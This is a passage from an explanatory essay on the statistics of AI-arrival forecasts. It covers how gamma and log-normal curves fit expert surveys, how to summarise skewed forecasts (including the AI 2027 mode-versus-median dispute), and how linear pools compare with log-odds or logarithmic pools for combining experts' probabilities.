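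An example shows how much the tails depend on the family. Suppose an expert in 2026 gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. (These are the median LEAP dates for AGI, but the example drops LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100.) The table shows a gamma curve and a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Both curves minimise the squared differences, in years, from the expert's dates.

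| Chance of arrival | Expert's answer (years from 2026) | Gamma | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | not asked | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 13 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 24 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 75% | 39 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| 95% | not asked | 70 | 84 |
| 99% | not asked | 100 | 142 |

Both curves match each of her answers to within a year. The gamma curve fits slightly better, but nobody's forecast for 2050 is precise to within a year, so the better fit is no reason to trust its tails. The gamma curve gives about a 4% chance of arrival within four years and a 95% date of about 2096, while the log-normal gives about 1% and 2110. An official preparing for arrival by 2030 would therefore be relying on a probability that differs more than threefold depending on which curve the analyst chose.

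The analyst can learn more about the tails by asking another question, but not by more elaborate fitting, because the existing answers don't contain the information. For the late tail, the most useful question is "What is the probability that this happens by 2100?" The gamma curve implies 96% and the log-normal 93%. If she says 95%, both are about right, but if she says 80%, which is also consistent with her other answers, both are far too high. The analyst can check the early tail in the same way by asking for the probability by 2030.

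### Curves that always reach 100%

Neither family would work for an answer of 80% by 2100, because both must eventually reach 100%. Every ordinary probability distribution over dates must do the same, including Adamczewski's interpolated curves. The finding that the choice of curve barely matters is therefore not evidence for or against this assumption, because all of those curves share it.

Assuming a gamma curve can completely override one of a respondent's answers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 60, and writes "never" for 90%. ESPAI's analysts enter her third answer as 100 million years. The least-squares gamma curve goes through her first two answers and reaches 90% after about 135 years. By year 100 million it is at 100% instead of her 90%, which adds a penalty of only 0.01. Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the exact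 number they substituted for "never", as one would expect if the curve reaches 100% long before any number they might have picked. Using log loss would not solve this problem, because it would penalise the third miss so heavily that the curve would have to fit her first two answers badly.

Few people wrote "never" about HLMI, but others may have meant it when they gave extreme answers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another survey that fitted gamma curves by least squares, respondents had to answer every question to continue. Some explained in the comment box that their extreme answers meant the scenario would never happen or was impossible.

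The fixed-years answers on FAOL are a bigger worry. The median answers were 2% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years. A gamma curve through these two points reaches 50% after about 160 years, and a log-normal curve after about 230. Someone who gave these answers might believe either, or might think the chance will never pass 30%. For respondents who gave 0% for all three dates, any curve that stays near zero for 50 years and rises afterwards fits almost perfectly, so least squares alone can't determine whether their 50% date is 100 years away or 10,000.

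The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 93 years after the survey and 43 years past the last date in the fixed-years question. For people who answered that question and gave a probability well below 50% at year 50, the rest of the curve comes from the analysts' assumptions. The 2047 date for HLMI is better supported, since it lies within the range of dates the survey asked about.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own results, which put a 50% chance of "human-level machine intelligence" at 2060. They defined this as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also smoothed the answers with LOESS, a method that assumes no particular family. Their main curve was steeper than the smoothed one, and they suspect this is partly because the gamma is forced to rise to 100%. That can't be the only cause, because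 a plain average of the same people's gamma curves was also less steep than the main curve. Their main method takes the median shape and the median scale across respondents, which must account for some of the steepness. The 50% date hardly changed between the methods, so the problem mostly affects the far end of the curve.

This is simple to fix if the survey asked for the probability that the milestone is never reached. The analyst fits an ordinary curve *G* for the arrival date, assuming the milestone is eventually reached, and multiplies it by *π*, the expert's probability that it is. The resulting curve levels off at *π* instead of 100%. Suppose the expert in the table gives 80% by 2100 and 15% to "never", so *π* is 85%. The analyst divides each of the expert's probabilities by 0.85 before fitting *G*. Her 25%, 50% and 75% become 29%, 59% and 88%, and her 80% by 2100 becomes a fourth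 point at 94%. Multiplying the fitted curve by 0.85 then converts it back to her original scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question collects nearly the same information, with 2100 in place of "ever". An analyst can therefore fit its dates directly with a beta curve that ends in 2100 and scale the curve down in the same way. The curve doesn't cover the years after 2100, which the panelists didn't forecast.

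## Mean, median and mode of a skewed forecast

Most readers want a single year from a full forecast curve. Arrival forecasts have a long right tail, so the mean, median and mode (the most likely year) can be decades apart, and someone has to choose between them. If the forecast were a bell curve centred on 2050, all three would be 2050.

### Three best guesses

The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the most likely date, where the probability density peaks. The best guess among them depends on how much each kind of error matters.

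Suppose a forecaster has to name one date, *a*, and receives a penalty that depends on the true date, *T*. If the penalty is the squared error, (*T* − *a*)², its expected value is the variance of *T* plus the squared distance between *a* and the mean of *T*. Her choice of *a* doesn't affect the variance, so she should name the mean.

If the penalty is the absolute error, |*T* − *a*|, naming a slightly later date raises the forecaster's penalty when arrival comes before *a* and lowers it by the same amount when arrival comes after. Moving later reduces her expected penalty as long as the chance of arrival by *a* is below 50%, so she should name the median. If only naming the right year earns a prize, she should name the mode.

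For example, a log-normal forecast with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale puts about two-thirds of the probability between 3.7 and 27 years from now.

| Summary | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then | Chance of arrival within six months either side | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 3.7 | 16% | 6.6% | 13.2 years | 25.1 years |
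| Median | 10 | 50% | 4.0% | 11.3 years | 22.6 years |
| Mean | 16.5 | 69% | 2.1% | 12.6 years | 21.6 years |

The mean, median and mode each do best on a different measure, but none of them does well. The mode has only about a one in fifteen chance of being right to within six months, and the median misses by 11 years on average.

For a log-normal forecast with median *m* and log-scale spread *σ*, the mode is *m* e^(−*σ*²) and the mean is *m* e^(*σ*²/2). With a median of 10 years and a spread of 0.5, the mode is 7.8 years and the mean is 11.3, so it hardly matters which one the forecaster reports. With a spread of 1.5, they are 1.1 and 30.8 years. A forecaster who becomes less certain but keeps the same median therefore gets an earlier mode and a later mean. Readers might think she now expects AI sooner if they see only her modes, or later if they see only her means.

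The mean also depends heavily on the far tail, which forecasters know least about. Moving 1% of the probability from 50 years away to 5,000 years away adds almost 50 years to the mean but doesn't change the median or the mode. Still, the mean is the right number for some purposes. Under the log-normal forecast above, a foundation that spends $1 million a year until transformative AI arrives should expect to spend $16.5 million in total.

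### When it might never happen

If a forecast includes any chance that transformative AI never arrives, it has no usable mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains why under two readings of "never". If "never" counts as infinitely far away, even a 1% chance of it makes the mean infinite. If "never" isn't a date, the mean is undefined because that outcome has no value to average.

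When a forecast includes some chance that transformative AI never arrives, the usual fix is to report the conditional mean, which is the average time to arrival assuming that AI does arrive. This can be misleading, because the conditional mean can fall when a forecaster becomes more sceptical. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of arrival in 10 years, 30% in 40 years and 20% in 200 years, for a mean of 57 years. She then decides that if AI takes longer than 40 years it will never arrive, and moves the last 20% to "never". Her conditional mean falls to about 21 years.

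A forecast can have an infinite mean even if eventual arrival is certain. If the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after *t* years is 10/(10 + *t*), the median is 10 years, but that chance falls so slowly that the mean is infinite.

A forecast that includes a chance of "never" still has a median date as long as arrival is more likely than not. If the log-normal curve in the table describes the date assuming arrival, then adding a 20% chance of "never" moves the overall median from 10 years to 14, and a 40% chance moves it to 26. At 50% there is no median date, which accurately reflects the forecaster's belief. The mode and the conditional mean stay at 3.7 and 16.5 years whatever the chance of "never", so anyone who reports one of them has to state that chance separately.

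### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is known for expecting advanced AI very soon. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show how much is left out when a forecast is reduced to a single year. The forecast is for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Kokotajlo and his co-authors define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. As Ord reported it in March 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave TED-AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

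The best argument for quoting the mode, 2028, is that a detailed scenario of how TED-AI might arrive has to be set in some year, and 2028 is the most likely. But the most likely period depends on how long the periods are. Ord also splits the forecast by US presidential term, which gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term is therefore the most likely, even though the most likely year falls in the current one. Similarly, the log-normal example peaks at 3.7 years on an ordinary time axis but at 10 years on a logarithmic one.

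The median doesn't have this problem, since half the probability lies before it on any scale. It is also easy to check over many forecasts, because about half the events should happen before their medians. It is probably what most people mean when they give a "timeline". *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* offers this as a guess, because Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold, Epoch AI and ESPAI all say explicitly that they use the median. But one reader of the note commented that they usually think in terms of the mode, which makes timelines look shorter.

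Ord thinks the median is often better than the mode but still a poor summary here. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone to take that to mean roughly three to five years. But Kokotajlo put about 10% on the following year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Ord prefers to give an 80% range or show the whole curve, and he wants planners to take the whole distribution into account.

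Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. Someone worried about AI risk might say the world could change within a few years, while someone more conservative might say 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast. The two people may still disagree about the probabilities, but they would have to state them to find out.

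### The year in "AI 2027"

The choice between mode and median became a public dispute over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI within about three years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues described the scenario as their best guess about what the arrival of such AI might look like. Yet when they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

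Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing the scenario, but it had moved by the launch. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one in five chance of moving that quickly.

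One critic found it a little disingenuous to build the scenario around the most likely year when the medians were later. The critic argued that a story set in 2029 or 2030 would still have seemed alarmingly soon to the public, and that if 2027 passed without the events the scenario described, people would dismiss its authors and miss their point. Ord shares this worry because many media outlets treated the illustrative scenario as a firm prediction.

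Lifland replied that naming the mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15% and 85% quantiles and the authors are open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise between the authors, and the others found 2027 plausible enough. Rewriting a nearly finished draft would also have taken a lot of work. Lifland later conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said more generally that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

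Alexander estimated that 2027 was near the 20% quantile, so it meets Lifland's first condition. The mode of the log-normal example, at 16%, only just meets it, and the mode of a wider log-normal would not. Whether the choice was explained openly enough is less clear. Alexander explained it at the launch, but the authors did not state on the scenario's front page until November 2025 that 2027 was the mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The year is easier to defend as a setting than as a title, since far more people see the title than read any explanation.

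Writing a scenario one step at a time can also produce a date well before the mode. Suppose a project has four stages, each most likely to take six months but sometimes taking much longer. (Each follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of six months.) Adding up the most likely durations gives two years. If the stages' delays are independent, the most likely total is three and a half years, and the chance of finishing within two is only 5%. The gap arises because each stage can finish at most six months early but can run late by any amount. It would be smaller if delays tended to occur together.

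Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, but the year began as Kokotajlo's median for the whole sequence, not as the sum of the most likely length of each step. The example is a better warning for readers who treat other step-by-step scenarios as forecasts.

The mix of statistics caused more confusion when the authors published later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), by the scenario's authors, complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with the date that the group's new forecasting model gives when every input is at its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of the model's simulated dates. In the four-stage project, for instance, the stages' median durations add up to 40 months, but the median total is 46. The *Washington Post* also compared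 the old mode with Kokotajlo's own new medians.

The authors admit that they hadn't made their old medians or new mode easy to find. Using the old mode as the starting point also exaggerated a real change. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Starting from 2027 instead makes the move look a year longer. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035.

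The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both authors' TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, depending on the author, so for some of them the median may now fall in 2027. That year had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI less than three years before, and later the authors' mode. They also forecast that a narrower milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, will probably arrive in 2027. This was a big change too, since three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Both November forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown.

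Mowshowitz (2026) expects fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. A change from 45% to 55% turns "probably not in 2027" into "probably in 2027", but hardly any plan should depend on the difference.

### LEAP's two-part question

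In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

A single person who held all the experts' median views would have a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 and an overall median around 2057. Her mode would be in the 2040s. Her mean, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, would be about 2054 if we draw straight lines between her dates. That mean must be finite because the condition excludes later dates. Her overall mean is undefined unless she also says what happens in the 20% of cases where AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

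Strictly speaking, nobody can get the panel's overall median forecast by multiplying its medians, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Here are two invented panels of three people:

| Panel and expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| A2 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| A3 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
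| **Median of panel A** | **80%** | **50%** | **48%** |
| B1 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B2 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| B3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Median of panel B** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Both panels would publish the same two medians, 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median overall forecast is 48% in panel A and 25% in panel B.

The real error is probably smaller, because people who are surer that AGI will arrive probably also tend to expect it sooner. If the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would be in the middle of each, and 40% would be exactly right. The Institute could settle this with the answers it already has by multiplying each panelist's own probabilities and then taking the median of the results.

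### Reporting a forecast in a sentence

Adamczewski, Ord and others have suggested short ways to report a forecast that keep at least some of its uncertainty. The table compares them using the forecaster just described, again with straight lines between her dates.

| Format | What readers would hear |
| --- | --- |
| Median only | 2057 |
| 20% and 80% dates | Unlikely (20%) by 2039, but probable (80%) by 2100 |
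| Quartiles | 25% by 2042, 50% by 2057, 75% by 2091 |
| 80% range | Between 2033 and some time after 2100, if ever |
| Ord's wording | We can't rule it out before 2035, and it will probably happen before 2100 |

Adamczewski recommends reporting the years by which the forecast reaches 20% and 80% probability. For ESPAI's 2023 round, with the questions on tasks and occupations combined, his one-sentence summary is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) by 2103. A reader told only the median year, 2073, could not guess either date. If the one-sentence summary is too long, he would settle for saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This shorter version loses a lot, because a reader could easily take 2048 for the earliest plausible date, although a fifth of the probability lies before it.

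His fuller version also reports how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. No summary of the combined curve can show this spread, and reporting it keeps readers from mistaking "20% by 2048" for a consensus.

A forecast can be given as three numbers, the median and the two quartiles that bound the middle half of the probability. US colleges report their students' test scores this way, so the general public should be able to understand the format, though some people doubt that their friends would understand three numbers better than two. The main drawback is that half the probability lies outside the quartiles. An 80% range leaves out less, but its late end is often so distant or uncertain that it can only be given as "after 2100".

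Ord imagines a policymaker who has finally understood Kokotajlo's forecast and sums it up as having no idea when AI will arrive, because it could come next year or in six presidential terms, with a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord admits that this summary undersells the forecast but thinks it is much better than "4 years". For general use, he suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord's own median for transformative AI is still 2038, but he can't rule out arrival within nine months.

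This wording is easy to remember and acknowledges that AGI could arrive early. But it doesn't fit every group of leading forecasters. Someone with the LEAP experts' median views would give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving before 2040. "Can't rule out" is also vague. It could mean 1% or 30%, and an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for 2030 would want to know which. Adamczewski avoids this problem by printing the number next to the word, as in "unlikely (20%)".

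None of these formats reliably shows the chance of non-arrival. For the forecaster in the table, one more clause would add it: a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 60% by 2065, and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

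## Averaging the experts' probabilities or their odds

Once every expert has a full curve, the analyst has to combine them into one. Most analysts average the experts' probabilities, but some forecasters prefer to average the odds. The two methods can give very different answers when the experts disagree.

Suppose two experts both give log-normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale. The early expert's median is 5 years from now and the late expert's is 45. The early expert gives a 50% chance of arrival within 5 years, while the late expert gives 1.4%. An analyst who trusts them equally gets a combined chance of 26% by averaging their probabilities, or 11% by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

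### The two calculations

The linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities at each date. If expert *i* has the cumulative curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) and the weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled curve is

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + …

With two equal weights, the chance of arrival within 5 years is (50% + 1.4%)/2 = 25.7%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 1.4% chance means odds of 0.014/0.986 = 0.0142, or about 1 to 70. To take the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back to a probability:

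*O*(*t*) = *O*₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × *O*₂(*t*)^*w*₂ × …, where *O*ᵢ(*t*) = *F*ᵢ(*t*)/(1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*))

*F*(*t*) = *O*(*t*)/(1 + *O*(*t*))

The geometric mean of the two experts' odds is √(1 × 0.0142) = 0.119, which gives a probability of 0.119/1.119 = 10.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many writers call this method "averaging log odds".

| Years from now | Early expert | Late expert | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
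| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18% | 0.1% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.4% | 26% | 11% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% | 41% | 32% |
| 15 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 98.6% | 50% | 74% | 89% |

Both methods put the median at 15 years, because the two forecasts are mirror images around that date on a logarithmic scale. The linear pool is more spread out, with a middle 80% that runs from about 2 to 105 years, compared with about 5 to 46 for the odds pool. Each expert's 90% date is 13 times as far away as their 10% date, while for the odds pool the ratio is less than 10. Averaging the odds has therefore produced a forecast that is proportionally more confident than either expert's, even though their medians differ ninefold.

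### The case for averaging probabilities

The linear pool is much more common. According to Adamczewski, every earlier analysis of ESPAI averaged the fitted curves this way, and the LEAP team does the same for its pooled curves, though its headline figures are medians. The method is easy to calculate and explain, and simple averages have a good record. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that equal weighting is hard to beat, even for methods that should do better in theory. Most of that research combined single numbers, such as forecasts of GDP growth, so it supports averaging probabilities only indirectly.

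The linear pool is most clearly justified when one expert is right and the analyst has no idea which. If the early and late experts are each 50% likely to have the correct model, the chance of arrival within 5 years is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1.4%, which is the linear pool. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies partly on this argument.

The linear pool also preserves disagreement. If half the experts expect arrival in the 2030s and the other half expect it in the 2080s, the pooled curve rises in both decades and stays almost flat in between. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, which let the LEAP team separate uncertainty from disagreement. The arithmetic also works when an expert answers 0%, which just lowers the average.

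Finally, if each expert's probabilities add up to 100%, so do the linear pool's. The post gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the odds for each outcome separately gives 32.5% three times, for a total of 97.5%. The linear pool gives each outcome one third. An analyst could rescale the 32.5% figures to make them add up, but then the probability of one outcome would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

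### Why linear pools are underconfident

The linear pool's best-known fault is that it makes good forecasts too cautious. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two experts each find an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each expert then gives a calibrated forecast of either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the linear pool gives 80%.

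The same two statisticians, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the analysis to whole curves. Linear pooling tends to widen them, and the problem gets worse as the experts' means move apart, a point made in the abstract of *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. A worked example in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a sense of the size. It has three equally skilled forecasters. If their combined forecast were properly calibrated, its average variance would equal the average squared error of its mean. The linear pool has an average variance of about 4.2 and an average squared error of only 2.8. (Averaging the forecasters' quantiles brings the variance down to 3.5, which is still too high.)

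But widening helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why linear pools work well in practice. Arrival forecasts may well be too narrow. In ESPAI, the question format alone doubled the typical wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, and no respondent's curve includes uncertainty about how they would have answered in the other format. For such forecasts, a linear pool, which is underconfident when experts are calibrated, could be about right.

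Statisticians can also correct the linear pool directly. In the beta-transformed linear pool, the analyst calculates the pooled probability and passes it through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both equal 1, nothing changes. If they are equal and larger than 1, probabilities move away from 50%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) covers the method for forecasts of when something will happen, the kind needed here. The analyst has to estimate the parameters and the weights from past forecasts and outcomes. Weather forecasters have plenty of both, but forecasts of transformative AI can't yet be compared with an actual arrival date.

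Another correction is to trim the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. This would be awkward for FAOL, the automation of all occupations, because Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the respondents' curves form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Trimming would leave no large central group to average, and the untrimmed average is a probability that hardly anyone holds.

### The case for averaging odds

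Low probabilities have little influence on a linear pool, however low they are. In one of Adamczewski's examples, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. If the second figure drops to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the second expert had good evidence for saying 0.1%, the linear pool loses most of that information.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* extended this point with a lottery example. Nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain.

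The lottery example works because readers already know that the tenth person is wrong. The post also has an example that goes the other way, in which two experts give the probability that the next 20 tosses of a coin will produce one particular sequence. One says about 1 in a million, the figure for a fair coin, and the other says 10%. Nobody would be likely to say 10% without inside knowledge, so the less extreme probability contains more information. The late expert's 1.4% could be like either case. It might be based on detailed knowledge of technical obstacles, or it might be the sort of number people give for anything that has never happened before.

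Another commenter built a simulation in which averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. Evidence about an event unfolds over time, starting from a 50% chance. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports the correct probability given the evidence so far. Experts who look later know more and tend to report more extreme probabilities. The analyst doesn't know when each expert looked, but can reasonably favour the better informed by giving extra influence to extreme probabilities, as averaging log odds does. The simulation is a plausible model of AI forecasting if experts differ mainly in how closely they follow the field, but a poor one if they have all read the same results and interpret them differently.

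Noise is another reason to average log odds rather than probabilities. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, point out that random errors in a probability near 100% mostly push it down, because there is little room above it, and errors near 0% mostly push it up. An average of noisy probabilities is therefore often too close to 50%. Averaging on an unbounded scale, such as log odds or the similar probit scale, reduces this bias.

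Even so, Satopää and his colleagues group the probit average with the ordinary mean and the median, as methods that are good at removing noise but bad at combining what different people know. The same is true of averaging log odds. In the example with two clues, both experts say 80%, so the geometric mean of their odds also gives 80%, but the right answer is 94%.

### Averaging odds is not always logarithmic pooling

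Many people treat the geometric mean of odds and the logarithmic pool as the same thing. They are the same for a yes-or-no event, but an arrival date has many possible values. The logarithmic pool combines the experts' densities, *f*ᵢ(*t*):

*f*(*t*) = *C* × *f*₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(*t*)^*w*₂ × …

The constant *C* makes the total probability 100%. If the forecasts cover a few separate periods, the analyst uses each period's probability instead of a density.

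Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive in one of three periods. One expert gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Period | Expert expecting early arrival | Expert expecting late arrival | Linear pool | Odds averaged on the cumulative curves | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 29% | 31% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% | 38% |
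| 3 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 29% | 31% |

To average odds on the cumulative curves, the analyst starts with each expert's probability of arrival by the end of each period. For arrival by the end of period 1, one expert gives 60% and the other 10%, or odds of 1.5 and 0.111. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.408, which is a pooled probability of 29%. For arrival by the end of period 2, the experts give 90% and 40%, or odds of 9 and 0.667, and the pooled probability is 71%. The pooled probability of arrival during period 2 is the difference, 42%.

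For the logarithmic pool, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each period. This gives 0.245, 0.300 and 0.245, which add up to 0.79. Dividing each by 0.79 gives 31%, 38% and 31%.

Both methods give period 2 more than 30%, although both experts said exactly 30%. This makes sense if each expert has separate, sound reasons for thinking one end unlikely, since period 2 is the only one neither has argued against. But if one expert is simply right and the other wrong, the chance of period 2 is 30% whoever is right, so a higher figure makes no sense.

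The logarithmic pool can also give different answers to the same question depending on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If the analyst merges periods 2 and 3 into one outcome, the probability of period 1 falls from 31% to 29%. The linear pool gives 35% either way. Pooling densities avoids an arbitrary choice of periods, but the result can still differ from pooling the answers to a yes-or-no question. For the early and late experts, pooling the densities gives another log-normal curve with a median of 15 years and a spread of 1. Under that curve, the probability of arrival within 5 years is 14%, compared with 11% from averaging the experts' odds for that date.

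### Updating before or after pooling

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. The experts could each update their forecasts before the analyst pools them, or the analyst could pool the old forecasts and update the result. If the experts agree on what the evidence means, it seems the order shouldn't matter. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

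The logarithmic pool has this property because both it and Bayes' rule multiply densities. To update a forecast, Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each date by the likelihood of the evidence, *L*(*t*), and rescales the total to 100%. If every expert updates before pooling, the pooled density contains *L*(*t*)^*w*₁ × *L*(*t*)^*w*₂ and so on. Since the weights add up to 1, this product is *L*(*t*), the same factor the analyst would have applied after pooling.

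The linear pool doesn't have this property, as the early and late experts show. Suppose 5 years pass and transformative AI hasn't arrived. The early expert had given this a 50% chance and the late expert 98.6%. Updating the linear pool cuts the early expert's weight from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.986) = 34%

and raises the late expert's to 66%. An analyst who instead waits for both experts to update, and then averages them equally, leaves the weights at 50%. The table gives the chance of arrival in the following 5 years under each procedure.

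| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 21% | 28% |
| Odds averaged on the cumulative curves | 24% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool of densities | 24% | 24% |

Averaging the experts' odds at each date on their cumulative curves also fails to give external Bayesianity, because the curves mix dates that the evidence has ruled out with dates that are still possible. Anyone who wants that property in an arrival forecast has to pool the experts' densities.

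Defenders of the linear pool can reply that its change in weights is correct. The early expert gave AI about a 50% chance of arriving in those 5 years and the late expert thought it very unlikely, so the fact that it didn't arrive is some evidence that the late expert has the better model. On this view, 21% is the right answer, and the analyst who gets 28% is wrong to reset the weights to 50%, because that ignores the evidence from the last 5 years. The logarithmic pool avoids inconsistency only by keeping the weights fixed, whichever expert turns out to be right.

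This reply is strong when one of the experts has roughly the right model, and weaker when each has part of the truth. No pooling method has every attractive property. *Aggregating forecasts*, another LessWrong post, summarises a survey of these methods. In that survey, requiring external Bayesianity leads to weighted geometric means, while requiring that answers not depend on how one groups the outcomes leads to weighted arithmetic means. The post concludes that the theoretical case is not clear-cut, which seems right.

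### Tests on questions with known answers

The largest tests come from forecasting tournaments. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log odds and made the result more extreme by an amount they fitted to the data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the methods this beat on the Brier score included the mean, the median and the beta-transformed linear pool. Without the adjustment, averaging log odds still did better than the mean and the median, but worse than some more complex methods.

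In a second test, an independent analyst compared pooling methods on 847 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, about half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The analyst scored each method with both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

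| Method | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best on every measure, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more. On the latest 330 questions in a later version of the comparison, the geometric mean of odds had a smaller lead on the Brier score, with 0.090 against the linear pool's 0.094. In a 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the two methods performed about equally well. The individual probabilities ranged only from 5% to 95%, where the methods rarely differ much.

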